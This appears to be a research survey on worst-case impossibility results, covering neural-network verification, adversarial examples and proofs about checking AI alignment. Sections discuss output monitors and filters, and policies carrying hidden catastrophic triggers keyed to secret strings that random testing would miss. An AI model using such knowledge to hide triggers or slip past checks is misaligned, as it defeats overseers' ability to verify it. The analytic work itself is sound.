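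Current frontier models are far larger. Leading American labs do not publish parameter counts, but Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2, released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. The benchmark closest to language models covers sentence classifiers, which take their input from a much larger language model that the verifier does not examine.

Most of the image questions are also local, covering only small changes to one picture. One benchmark required safety properties to hold in every state of a controlled system, and the winner settled all 12 of its questions, but those networks had at most 4,000 parameters and six inputs. The evidence therefore suggests that, despite the NP-completeness result, solvers can handle small networks and narrow questions about some larger ones.

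Verifiers can also be wrong. The satisfiability competition's organizers require checkable proofs, but for the network competition's organizers this is still a long-term goal. A program called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer questions, far more than any rival. The benchmark's designers had removed most questions with known violations, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. On other benchmarks, the organizers penalized ACT for ten answers.

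### Small changes that fool image classifiers

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a classifier give a wrong answer. Several theorems from 2018 and 2019 seemed to show that such examples are unavoidable. The theorems rely on concentration of measure, a property of many high-dimensional distributions. In a concentrated distribution, any region with a noticeable share of the probability is close to almost every point.

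Coin flips illustrate the argument. Suppose each input is a record of 10,000 fair flips, and a classifier errs only when there are at least 5,117 heads, which happens about 1% of the time. Nearly 99% of the remaining records have at least 4,884 heads, so an attacker can turn almost any record into an error by changing at most 233 flips, or 2.3% of them. With only 100 flips, the attacker would have to change up to 24% of them. Having the classifier err on a different set of records of the same size wouldn't help, because sets defined by a minimum number of heads have the fewest other records nearby.

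The general theorem has the same form. Let α be a classifier's ordinary error rate and ε the largest change the attacker may make. Then

error rate under attack ≥ h(α, ε),

where h(α, ε) is the smallest possible probability of lying within ε of a region that has probability at least α. The inequality holds for every classifier, however it was trained. Only a classifier that never errs escapes entirely. Justin Gilmer and colleagues proved a result of this kind in 2018 for points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, and later theorems covered all concentrated distributions.

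Photographs are not evenly spread over a sphere, so how much the theorems matter in practice depends on how concentrated real images are. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for measuring this, which searches for an error region that contains the required share of images and has as few other images as possible nearby. When the change to each pixel is limited, the method groups similar images into clusters, draws a many-dimensional box around each dense cluster, and treats everything outside the boxes as the error region. It then counts how many test images lie within ε of that region. When the overall distance is limited, it builds the region from balls instead.

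The table compares these measurements with the results of robust classifiers from 2018 and 2019. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs. A limit of 8/255 means each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, can change by at most 8.

| Data and permitted change | Ordinary error (region / classifier) | Measured limit under attack | Classifier's error under attack |
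|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 per pixel | 1.35% / 1.20% | 8.28% | 10.70% |
| MNIST, total distance 1.5 | 1.08% / 1.00% | 2.12% | 20.00% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per colour value | 14.22% / 12.70% | 29.21% | 52.96% |

In the first row, the classifier was already close to the limit. In the other two, concentration accounts for at most slightly more than half of the error. The true limits may be lower, since a better search could find a region with fewer images nearby. Mahloujifar and colleagues reasonably concluded that the theorems were no reason to give up on more robust classifiers. But they had shown only that a suitable error region exists, not that a training method can produce a classifier whose errors are confined to it.

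The search could also place errors anywhere, regardless of what the images show, whereas real classifiers tend to err on ambiguous pictures. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) therefore restricted the search to regions where the correct label is uncertain enough. This can only raise the measured limit, because it leaves fewer regions to choose from. All these measurements concern particular datasets of small images, and the coin-flip example shows that concentration can increase with the number of dimensions.

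Later progress supports the 2019 conclusion. By 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues had trained a CIFAR-10 classifier that correctly classified about 94% of unaltered images and about 74% after a standard set of attacks with the 8/255 limit. Its 26% error under attack is half that of the 2018 classifier. Mahloujifar and colleagues had measured a limit of 18% for a region with a similar ordinary error of about 6%. Most of the earlier gap therefore came from training methods that people could improve.

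Guarantees against every possible attack lag far behind results against known attacks. Surviving known attacks does not prove that a classifier is robust, and Mahloujifar and colleagues note that new attacks quickly broke most early defences. For the 2026 verification competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained image classifiers to be easier to verify. With the 8/255 limit on CIFAR-10, the better of the two was right on 57% of unaltered images, and α,β-CROWN proved it both right and robust on 35%. With a limit of 2/255, the highest accuracy on unaltered images was 85% and the highest proven figure was 66%, from different networks.

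### How the choice of benchmarks affects the results

The success rate on these classifiers also depends on which questions are selected. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 questions about six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes) per question, and it failed to settle 5% of them. The competition then used 60 of these questions, deliberately overrepresenting the slow and unsettled ones. The verifier failed on 37% of that sample, partly because the time limit was shorter, averaging six minutes.

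Other choices make benchmarks easier than the systems they represent. The vision-transformer benchmark uses few layers and replaces one standard component with a simpler one. Another benchmark replaces the main part of an object detector with a much smaller network. A third merges several database networks into one because verifiers could not handle the original arrangement. The competing teams then voted on which benchmarks to include in the main track.

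Progress is also hard to measure because the benchmarks change from year to year. The main track of the network competition had 16 benchmarks in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and 24 in 2026. In the satisfiability competition, the best sequential score fell from 327 to 276 between those years, but the formulas were different, so the drop does not mean that solvers became worse.

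Competition organizers look for challenging formulas. Of the 300 ordinary submissions they used in 2025, 62 had no known answer beforehand. Solvers may therefore succeed more often in everyday use than in competitions. But everyday use is selective too, because engineers who get no answer from a solver can rewrite the formula, break it into parts or drop the question, while those who get answers keep sending similar formulas. A high success rate in industry partly reflects people learning which questions to ask, so it is weak evidence about questions they have abandoned or never tried.

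## How often worst-case results were softened or confirmed

Nobody appears to have published a systematic count of how often worst-case results were later softened or confirmed on ordinary inputs. The nearest studies cover only the worst case. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson, 2021) followed 113 families of algorithms and recorded 276 first algorithms and later improvements. It counted only improvements that reduced the worst-case growth of the running time, so the smoothed analysis of the simplex method would not qualify. *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds* (Liu, 2021) collected worst-case lower bounds for the same families and found that over three-quarters of the problems already have algorithms with worst-case running times very close to optimal.

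Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, comes closer because he started from a fixed list of the 69 systems that NIST posted in 2017 as candidates for quantum-resistant standards. He counted a system as broken if a published attack on its smallest version took fewer computing resources than finding a key for AES-128, a standard cipher. If this was unclear, he counted it as unbroken. By November 2023, researchers had broken 33 of the 69 (48%). These included 12 of the 48 (25%) that were still unbroken after the first round of review, and 10 of the 28 (36%) that NIST chose for the second round.

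The ten failures in the last group are failures of particular systems, not of theorems, and they are not independent. Four of the systems were broken in one paper and two more in another, so the ten failures came from about six discoveries.

### A tally of 17 cases

The table below lists cases discussed so far in which separate, later work followed up on a worst-case result or a widely used assumption of worst-case hardness. This later work studied the task on random, perturbed or real inputs, achieved a weaker goal, or undermined an assumption. Closely related results share a row, and a case is mixed if some of the later work softened the original claim and some confirmed it. The table leaves out textbook examples such as sorting, vertex cover and the halting problem.

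| Field | Task | Worst-case result | Sequel | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization | Simplex method | 1972 | 2001: fast under noise | Softened (inputs) |
| Optimization | Knapsack | 1972 | 2003: fast with random values | Softened (inputs) |
| Optimization | k-means clustering | 2009 | 2009: fast under noise | Softened (inputs) |
| Optimization | Two-player equilibria | 2004 | 2005: easy in random games; 2006: hard under noise | Mixed |
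| Learning | Guessing a threshold | 1988 | 2021: few errors if the adversary cannot aim precisely | Softened (inputs) |
| Learning | Training neural networks | 1988 | 2021: noise helps with two layers; 2023: but not with three | Mixed |
| Learning | Identifying a language | 1967 | 1988: no easier with random examples; 2024: generation is possible | Mixed |
| Learning | Avoiding hallucinations | 2024 | 2025: rare with enough data, but common for facts seen once | Mixed |
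| Complexity | Satisfiability | 1971 | 2001: random formulas need long resolution proofs; 2025: solvers finish most competition formulas | Mixed |
| Complexity | Largest clique | 1972 | 2016: a powerful family of methods fails on random networks | Confirmed |
| Complexity | Bounds based on the Exponential Time Hypothesis | From 1999 | 2026: refutation | Assumption fell |
| Cryptography | Breaking knapsack keys | 1972 | 1982: fast attack on almost all keys | Softened (inputs) |
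| Cryptography | Lattices and discrete logarithms | Assumed | 1980s and 1996: random cases as hard as the worst | Confirmed |
| Cryptography | Structured lattices | Assumed | 2026: much faster quantum algorithm for some cases | Assumption fell |
| Cryptography | Obfuscating programs | 2001 | 2021: weaker kind achieved | Softened (goal) |
| Verification | Checking neural networks | 2017 | 2026: programs settle most competition questions | Softened (inputs) |
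| Verification | Robust image classifiers | 2018 | 2019: limits on real images leave room for improvement | Softened (inputs) |

The totals by field are:

| Field | Softened (inputs) | Softened (goal) | Confirmed | Assumption fell | Mixed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Learning | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Complexity | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Cryptography | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
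| Verification | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| All | 7 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 17 |

Later work softened eight of the 17 results (47%) and confirmed two (12%). Some of these labels are debatable. The planted clique result is labeled confirmed, though large planted cliques are easy to find, and the result on checking neural networks is labeled softened based on evidence that covers only small networks and narrow questions. If both counted as mixed, seven results would be softened and one confirmed.

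The travelling salesman problem would be another mixed case. *Smoothed Analysis of Local Search* reports that noise helps with finding good tours, but it does not help with finding the best one. The table omits this problem because the theorem about finding the best tour also covers knapsack.

### Two other inclusion rules

A narrower rule would count only negative results that cover every method for a task. It would exclude the original results on the simplex method, k-means and two-player equilibria, because each concerns a single algorithm.

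A wider rule would add other well-known examples, such as paging, in which a computer decides what to keep in a small, fast memory. Roughgarden explains that every deterministic policy has a sequence of requests on which it always misses, meaning that the requested item is never in the fast memory. But programs tend to reuse recent data. Susanne Albers and colleagues proved in 2005 that evicting the item that has gone unused for longest works well if every run of w consecutive requests involves at most about √w different items. With room for 10,000 items, this policy misses at most 1% of the time.

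Roughgarden describes four more successes:

- Several NP-hard clustering problems have fast algorithms if the best grouping would stay the same when distances change by up to a factor of two.
- Noise greatly speeds up a local search method for splitting a network in two.
- Linear programming can recover a signal from few measurements if most of its components are zero.
- A fast algorithm can identify the topics in a set of documents if each topic has a word that strongly signals it.

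The sixth addition is the Hamiltonian path problem, which is to find a route that visits every point of a network exactly once. It is NP-complete, but *Algorithmic Applications of Hypergraph and Partition Containers* (2022) notes that it can be solved in expected linear time on random networks.

| Inclusion rule | Cases | Softened | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results that cover every method | 14 | 6 (43%) | 2 (14%) |
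| Main table | 17 | 8 (47%) | 2 (12%) |
| Main table plus six well-known examples | 23 | 14 (61%) | 2 (9%) |

The worst-case result was softened in all six added examples, which is expected because most of them come from a review of successes. Textbooks can mislead in the other direction because, as Roughgarden warns, undergraduate courses cherry-pick problems on which worst-case analysis works well.

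### Why these shares are not a base rate

These cases do not give a base rate for how often later work softens worst-case results, because researchers did not choose them at random. Bodo Manthey's *Smoothed Analysis of Local Search Algorithms* (2015) describes smoothed analysis as a method for cases where worst-case analysis fails to explain how an algorithm performs in practice. Researchers therefore mostly applied it to algorithms they already knew to be fast.

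Theorists can also choose their assumptions with the answer in mind. Bach and colleagues reject proving a bound in terms of whatever quantities are mathematically convenient and then looking for reasons why those quantities might be small in practice. With enough assumptions to choose from, theorists could soften many results on paper without explaining anything about real inputs.

Cryptographers have the opposite bias because they look for problems that are hard on random inputs. Their search adds confirmed cases to the count, although Bernstein's figures suggest that many promising candidates fail.

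Many other worst-case results have no follow-up work to count. The proof of the lower bound for sorting, for example, also covers the average case with almost no change, so nobody had to confirm it separately. Where an algorithm nearly matches the worst-case lower bound, as for most of the problems in Liu's study, researchers have less reason to look for ways to avoid it. A full count would include many results of both kinds, so the share that were softened would probably be well below 47%.

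Recent results have also had less time to attract follow-up work. OpenAI's disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, for example, was weeks old in early December 2026. In the eight softened cases, the follow-up took from less than a year to 33 years to appear, and in half of them it took at least 20 years.

### Features that went with each outcome

In four of the softened cases (the simplex method, k-means, knapsack and guessing a threshold), the hard inputs need precise tuning, which random noise disrupts. Hard two-player games and three-layer networks, however, remain hard under noise. A researcher can look for such tuning by adding noise to a known hard input and rerunning the algorithm, but the result depends on the kind of noise, as it did for the Klee-Minty cube.

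A worst-case-to-average-case reduction is the best evidence that random inputs are as hard as the worst ones, because it is a proof. However, it only shows that they are linked, so an attack on one can be an attack on both, as happened with some structured lattices in 2026.

Practical success was another good sign that a worst-case result would not be fully confirmed. Users got fast results from the simplex method, k-means, the Lemke-Howson algorithm for equilibria, neural network training and satisfiability solvers before theorists could explain why. Two of the five worst-case results were softened, three were mixed and none was fully confirmed. This is partly true by definition, since success in practice means that at least some useful inputs are easy.

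Long practical failure tells us less about theory than about practice. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted despite such failure, but the failure correctly suggested that no fast method for hard formulas of ordinary size was close.

Weakening the goal helped when users could accept less than the original theorem demanded, as with obfuscation and language generation.

These patterns come from the 17 cases, so they are hypotheses about other theorems. To test them, someone would have to list recent negative results, record these features for each, and wait to see which results later work softens.

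### Impossibility results about AI

*Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey by Mario Brcic and Roman Yampolskiy, provides a second sample. Its main table has 44 named entries, grouped by the source of the impossibility. The survey doesn't track follow-up work, so it can't show how often results were softened, but it gives a rough idea of how many AI results depend on a worst case. The last column is an interpretation of each category and may not fit every entry.

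| Category | Entries | Usual form of argument |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 14 | Worst-case: a method that always works would lead to a contradiction |
| Intractability | 4 | Worst-case: the hardest inputs cost too much |
| Induction | 13 | Other: limited evidence fits several conclusions |
| Indistinguishability | 7 | Other: different situations look the same to the observer |
| Trade-offs | 5 | Other: two or more desirable properties conflict |
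| Deduction and induction | 1 | Both |

On this reading, 18 of the 44 entries (41%) are mainly worst-case arguments and 25 (57%) are of other kinds. The boundary is blurred. For example, Gold's theorem about identifying languages concerns induction but relies on an adversary who chooses the order of the examples.

The difference matters because a trade-off can affect ordinary data, without an adversary. Suppose a medical test is used on two groups of 1,000 people, and the disease affects 500 people in the first group and 200 in the second. In both groups, the test detects 80% of cases, and 80% of its positive results are correct. In the first group, it finds 400 cases and gives 100 false alarms among 500 healthy people, a rate of 20%. In the second, it finds 160 cases and gives 40 false alarms among 800 healthy people, a rate of 5%. When the other two rates are the same in both groups, the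 false-alarm rates must differ if the disease is more common in one group, unless the test gives no false alarms or finds no cases. Adding noise to the data or choosing more typical patients would not remove the conflict.

Brcic and Yampolskiy also caution that some of the theorems are too specific, and that impossibility results become much less strict under uncertainty. For instance, even if a proof shows that no method can guarantee safety in every case, a method that fails very rarely may still be possible.

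## Impossibility proofs about checking an AI system

Alignment is the goal of making AI systems act according to human intentions or values. Proofs about checking alignment need a more exact definition, so theorists often assume a judge that labels each output acceptable or unacceptable. They call a system aligned if no input makes it produce an unacceptable output, then ask whether one procedure could correctly decide whether any given system is aligned. This is a worst-case question in two ways, because an adversary may choose both the system and the input on which it fails.

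### Rice's theorem and the prediction of harm

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the undecidability of the halting problem to nearly every question about what programs do. He proved that if some programs have a certain property of input-output behaviour and others lack it, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has that property. Questions about a program's structure can be easy, though. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which anyone can settle by counting.

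*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to harm. Suppose a procedure could always decide whether a program, run on a particular input, will harm people. For any program T and input I, one can write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation and then harms people. The new program harms people exactly when T halts on I. The procedure would therefore solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist.

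The proof is correct, but it rules out only a checker that always finishes, never approves a harmful program and never rejects a harmless one. The program in the proof is also unusual. Its harmful action is visible in the code, and the only uncertainty is whether the program ever reaches it. A cautious checker could reject every program that contains the action, though it would also reject some harmless ones. A monitor could let the program run and block the action if it comes up, without having to predict whether it will.

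*On Controllability of AI* (2020) points out that the proof applies only to checking arbitrary programs. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, develops the objection. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, engineers want to check the particular program they have written, and they can write it to be easier to check.

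Alfonseca and colleagues tried to block this reply by assuming that a superintelligent machine can run any program. If a machine would run every program it is given, including one that ends in harm, then no procedure can predict its behavior on every input. CSER answers that engineers could design a very capable AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. That is logically correct, but the restriction would make AI agents less useful, since they now routinely write and run code.

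Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate methods could predict harm with an arbitrarily small but nonzero error rate. CSER, on the other side, concedes that a system can be predictable in principle and still have consequences that nobody foresees in practice.

### Systems built to halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept Rice's theorem and propose building systems to which it does not apply. An ordinary feedforward neural network always halts because it performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and simple functions. If its input has L bits, alignment is decidable, because a checker can run the network on all 2^L inputs and apply the judge to each output.

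Checking every possible message is also "intractable", as Melo and colleagues acknowledge. A message of 100 characters, at eight bits each, has 2^800 possible values, or about 10^241. Melo and colleagues suggest 2^80 as a tractable scale, which is the number of possible ten-character messages. A million computers, each checking a billion messages a second, would still need 38 years to check them all. A guarantee of halting therefore makes the check possible in principle, but it is usually infeasible unless the checker can exploit some structure in the network.

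The paper also describes a way to avoid the search, in which designers would start from a finite set of parts that provably have the desired property and combine them only through operations that preserve it. This works for halting, because a finite number of layers that each take finite time take finite time in total. It also works for simple limits on outputs. For example, a last step that clips every output to between 0 and 1 guarantees that range, whatever the earlier layers do.

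However, many properties can be lost when things that have them are combined. For example, two numbers between 0 and 1 can add up to more than 1. Großmann cites the more worrying example of individually harmless answers that reveal dangerous information when combined. A designer therefore has to prove that each operation preserves alignment. Melo and colleagues leave the application to language models for future work.

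Their most practical proposal is to run the judge on every output and replace anything it rejects with a safe default. This needs one check per use instead of 2^L checks in advance, and the combined system provably never produces an output that the judge rejects. But the designer must first write a program that recognizes unacceptable outputs, which is a large part of the alignment problem. Some AI developers already filter outputs in a similar way with trained classifiers, but these come without a proof.

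Undecidability can return when a system runs in a loop, as an AI agent does when it takes its own output as new input, and the agent may decide for itself when to stop. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that a ReLU network only four nodes wide can carry out any computation if it runs repeatedly on its own output. Checking a single pass through a network of that width is NP-complete, and therefore decidable. A cap on the number of passes makes the loop equivalent to one long feedforward network, so checking it is decidable again. Developers commonly impose such caps on language models, but for an agent the cap also has to cover any programs it starts elsewhere.

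Gumbau Mezquita argues that assuming an AI system is finite does not really avoid the impossibility results. Checking a single finite system can be PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Checking all finite systems at once is undecidable, by a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. Since a self-modifying AI might turn into any finite system, Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a guarantee would have to cover them all.

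That conclusion does not hold for fixed hardware. A computer with M bits of memory has at most 2^M states, and these include every new version of itself that it could write. Trakhtenbrot's theorem is relevant only if the system can add memory without limit. For a fixed computer, the obstacle is again the size of the search, since even one megabit of memory allows 2^1,000,000 states.

### A logical formula written as a policy

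Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, offers a longer list of theorems and concludes that safe, highly capable AI faces fundamental barriers. In the main result about checking, Yao proves that it is coNP-complete to decide whether a policy (a rule that assigns an action to each input) is perfectly safe. The problem is in coNP because a single unsafe input is enough to prove a policy unsafe.

To show that it is also as hard as anything in coNP, Yao starts from the tautology problem, which is to decide whether a logical formula is true for every setting of its variables. Given a formula with m variables, the reduction builds a policy whose input is m bits, one for each variable. The policy acts safely if those values make the formula true, and unsafely otherwise. For the formula "(A and B) or not A", it behaves as follows:

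| A | B | Formula | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | Safe |
| True | False | False | Unsafe |
| False | True | True | Safe |
| False | False | True | Safe |

Adding "or not B" to the formula makes it true in all four rows, and the policy becomes perfectly safe. In general, the policy is perfectly safe exactly when the formula is a tautology, so a fast checker for policies would also check tautologies quickly. The argument is sound, but like the hardness proof for ReLU networks, it relies on systems built to contain a hard formula.

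Yao then extends the result to policies allowed a small error rate ε, the share of inputs on which they act unsafely. A policy with m input bits has 2^m possible inputs, so if it errs at all, its error rate is at least 2^(−m). The proof requires ε to be smaller than this, so a policy that meets the tolerance makes no errors, and the extension only restates the result for perfect safety.

The restriction undermines the conclusion that Yao draws. *The Alignment Trap* puts the tolerance for high-impact systems at 10^(−9) and places it inside the hard region for any sufficiently complex system. But the region shrinks as systems grow:

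| Input bits | Possible inputs | Tolerances the theorem covers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | Below 9.8 × 10^(−4) |
| 29 | 537 million | Below 1.9 × 10^(−9) |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | Below 7.9 × 10^(−31) |
| 800 | 6.7 × 10^240 | Below 1.5 × 10^(−241) |

At a tolerance of 10^(−9), the theorem applies only to policies with at most 29 input bits, so a computer can try every input (at most 537 million). For larger policies, random tests can separate a perfect policy from one whose error rate is clearly above the tolerance. Cases where the error rate is almost exactly at the tolerance can still be hard to decide.

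In another theorem, Yao ties a policy's catastrophic behaviour to a pseudorandom function with a secret key, and concludes that no efficient checker could detect this hidden trap. But the trap as constructed goes off on about half of all inputs, so 20 random tests would miss it only about once in a million attempts. Random tests would miss a trap that responds to a single secret string, like program C in the obfuscation proof. Such a trap would also almost never go off by accident, so the danger would come from somebody who knew the string.

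### Whether safe policies have measure zero

Yao also claims that the robustly safe policies have measure zero among the policies a ReLU network can represent. Measure generalizes length, area and volume; a line in a plane, for example, has measure zero because it has no area. If the claim were true, a network with randomly chosen parameters would have probability zero of being robustly safe.

The proof takes a network whose safety margin is at least ε and shifts its parameters slightly to reduce the margin. If the margin was exactly ε, the network is no longer robustly safe. Yao asserts that the same happens when the margin starts out larger. But Yao also states that the margin changes continuously with the parameters, so a small enough shift would leave a larger margin above ε. The argument therefore shows only that an arbitrarily small shift can make a network unsafe by this standard if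 its margin is exactly ε.

The set of safe policies can be large even when its boundary has zero size. Suppose a policy multiplies its input, a number between 0 and 1, by a parameter w, and it is safe if the result never exceeds 1. If w can lie anywhere between 0 and 2, the policies with w at most 1 are safe, which is half of them. The boundary is the single point w = 1, which has zero length. Requiring a margin of 0.1 moves the boundary to 0.9 and still leaves 45% of the policies. The safe set itself would have zero length if safety required w to equal exactly 1. Some requirements are that exact, but many safety rules set a limit, such as a maximum dose or speed, and allow a range of values on one side of it.

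Several of Yao's other results depend on the same claim. One states that training will almost surely never reach the safe set, but it assumes as an axiom that the set is thin. Another states that the safe set has measure zero at every positive tolerance, because the policies that meet a larger tolerance are a subset of those that meet a smaller one. The reverse is true, since a policy with an error rate of 0.5% meets a tolerance of 1% but not one of 0.1%.

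The paper's own simulation also contradicts the extension. Yao generated 50,000 random linear policies, and 186 of them (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 1%. If the policies within this tolerance had measure zero, the expected number would have been zero. A search could readily find policies that occur about once in 270 random samples, and training is much more directed than random sampling. The simulation does not show what share of large networks would pass, or how many policies would meet a limit stricter than 1%.

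A separate theorem counts policies instead of measuring volume. Four yes-or-no inputs give 16 possible cases and 2^16 = 65,536 possible policies, so if only one policy is safe, the safe share is 1 in 65,536. With ten inputs it is about 1 in 10^308. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that every case has only one safe answer. If only one of the 16 cases does, and either answer is safe in the rest, half of all policies are safe. The count also treats every policy as equally likely, which is as unrealistic here as it was for randomly written programs.

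### Soundness, completeness and speed

Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that no procedure for checking an AI system can be sound, complete and tractable, although any two of these are possible together. A procedure is sound if it never certifies a misaligned system, complete if it never rejects an aligned one, and tractable if it runs in polynomial time. Exhaustive solvers are sound and complete but can take exponential time. Fast methods that calculate bounds are sound but fail to certify some aligned systems. A procedure that approves every system is complete and tractable but not sound.

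The argument for giving up speed combines the NP-hardness of checking feedforward networks with Rice's theorem, which covers systems that can carry out any computation. Agarwal notes that deployed language models have fixed context windows and finite numerical precision, so only the NP-hardness result applies to them.

Agarwal claims that any non-trivial alignment property is hard to check, which is too broad for networks. For example, outputting 0 when all inputs are 0 is a non-trivial property, but we can check it by running the network once. Rice's theorem has no equivalent for systems that always halt quickly. Some of their non-trivial properties are hard to check, but others are easy.

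Agarwal's other theorem concerns the evidence that testing can provide. For example, a classifier might answer 1 whenever its input exceeds a threshold, and count as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Classifiers with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give the same answers except on inputs between those two numbers. A tester who never tries an input in that gap cannot tell them apart, so they must give both the same verdict, which either certifies the misaligned classifier or rejects the aligned one.

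The theorem limits testers who see only a system's outputs, but not verifiers that can examine its internals. Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system itself, and anyone who can read the threshold knows which classifier is aligned. Verification programs use a network's weights in the same way, which is how the earlier proof about ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) covered infinitely many inputs in two cases.

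Agarwal illustrates the trade-off with a network that has two inputs and 32 hidden nodes. The desired property is that the output is at least 0.5 throughout a certain square of inputs. A simple bounding method certified regions covering up to 49% of the square but was inconclusive for regions covering 64% or more. This is weak evidence for an impossibility, because the network reached only 95% accuracy on a grid of test points, so the property may be false in places, and because the method did not split the square into smaller pieces, as competitive verifiers do.

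Großmann cites the papers by Alfonseca and colleagues, Yao, and Agarwal in arguing that nobody can guarantee alignment in general, and adds that checking even simple properties of one idealized kind of transformer is EXPSPACE-complete, which is harder still. Großmann does not extend this to every restricted system. The argument for worst-case analysis is that a general guarantee must hold in rare and difficult cases as well as typical ones. That is a fair standard for a procedure that promises to certify any system, but a developer who needs to certify only one can choose a design with checking in mind.

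### How many clean tests a low failure rate requires

Statistical testing gives up certainty in exchange for a bound on the failure rate. Suppose a system fails on a share p of inputs, and testers draw n inputs independently from the same source. The chance that they see no failure is (1 − p)^n. To rule out a failure rate of p or more with 95% confidence, they need this chance to be at most 5%:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

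The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, holds because ln(0.05) is about −3.0 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free tests needed | Time at one test per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 50 minutes |
| 10^(−6) | 3 million | 35 days |
| 10^(−9) | 3 billion | 95 years |

A single failure among the tests raises the requirement from about 3/p to about 4.7/p.

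Current safety tests fall far short of the lower rows. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), the largest of eight sets of harmful prompts had 2,100. If a model passes them all, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.14%, or one in 701. A model that fails on one prompt in 1,000 has a 73% chance of passing every prompt in a widely used set of 313.

Large numbers of tests are feasible if machines can run and grade them. Yao calculates that a system making 1,000 decisions a second, with a failure rate of 10^(−9), would fail about every 11.6 days. At the same speed, three billion tests would take 35 days. The number of tests needed doesn't depend on the size of the system or the number of possible inputs, so sampling avoids the exponential work of checking every case.

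A theorem by Yao seems to rule out checking an AI system by testing it. For every finite set of tests, some policy passes them all and then fails on an input outside the set. The rule of three reverses the quantifiers. For every policy with a failure rate of at least p, a random set of 3/p tests exposes a failure at least 95% of the time. Both statements are true, but the rule requires that the policy not depend on which tests are drawn.

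The bound also applies only to the distribution the tests came from. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) reports that a system for turning written requirements into engineering models eventually succeeded in all 604 test cases. This puts its failure rate below 0.5% with 95% confidence, but, as the paper states, only for cases drawn from the same mixture as the tests.

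A small change in the mix of inputs can greatly raise a system's failure rate. Suppose a system passes three million tests, but 1% of its inputs in use are of a kind the tests never included, and it fails on a tenth of those. Its failure rate in use is then at least 0.1%, a thousand times the rate the tests appeared to rule out.

Researchers can also estimate the chance of meeting a kind of failure that no test has shown. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) tested bounds on this probability using 4,961 recorded sessions from the SWE-Chat dataset, drawing 3,000 at random in each of 1,000 trials. Because the full population was known, each bound could be checked against the true probability. But developers about to release a system have no complete list of future uses to sample from.

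Partial knowledge of those uses can still help. If no input is more than 100 times as common in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most 100 times the rate in testing. To rule out a rate of 10^(−6) in use, testers would need a bound of 10^(−8) in testing, or about 300 million clean tests. This calculation assumes that the system behaves the same way in both settings. It also fails if somebody can search for inputs that cause failures, because they may supply one that the testers would almost never have drawn.

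## Impossibility proofs about learning and combining human values

The checks in the previous section assume a judge of acceptable behaviour. To build one, developers have to infer what people want, turn it into a score for training, and decide what to do when people disagree. Theorists have proved that, for each of these tasks, no method works in every case. Faster computers would not help, because the obstacle is missing information or conflicting demands. How much the proofs matter in practice depends on the range of people, policies and opinions they cover.

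### Inferring preferences from choices

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward function combined with a planner. The reward function gives each action in each situation a value between −1 and 1. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour, including all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward function and the planner.

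Suppose a café customer always picks tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and tea over juice. Two opposite accounts fit these choices:

| Offer | Tea 1, coffee 0, juice −1; planner picks the highest | Tea −1, coffee 0, juice 1; planner picks the lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Tea or coffee | Tea | Tea |
| Coffee or juice | Coffee | Coffee |
| Tea or juice | Tea | Tea |

The accounts predict the same actions in every situation, so further observation cannot distinguish them. Asking the customer doesn't help either, because answering is also an action, and a planner that always picks the worst action would also give the worst answer. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs the observed behaviour.

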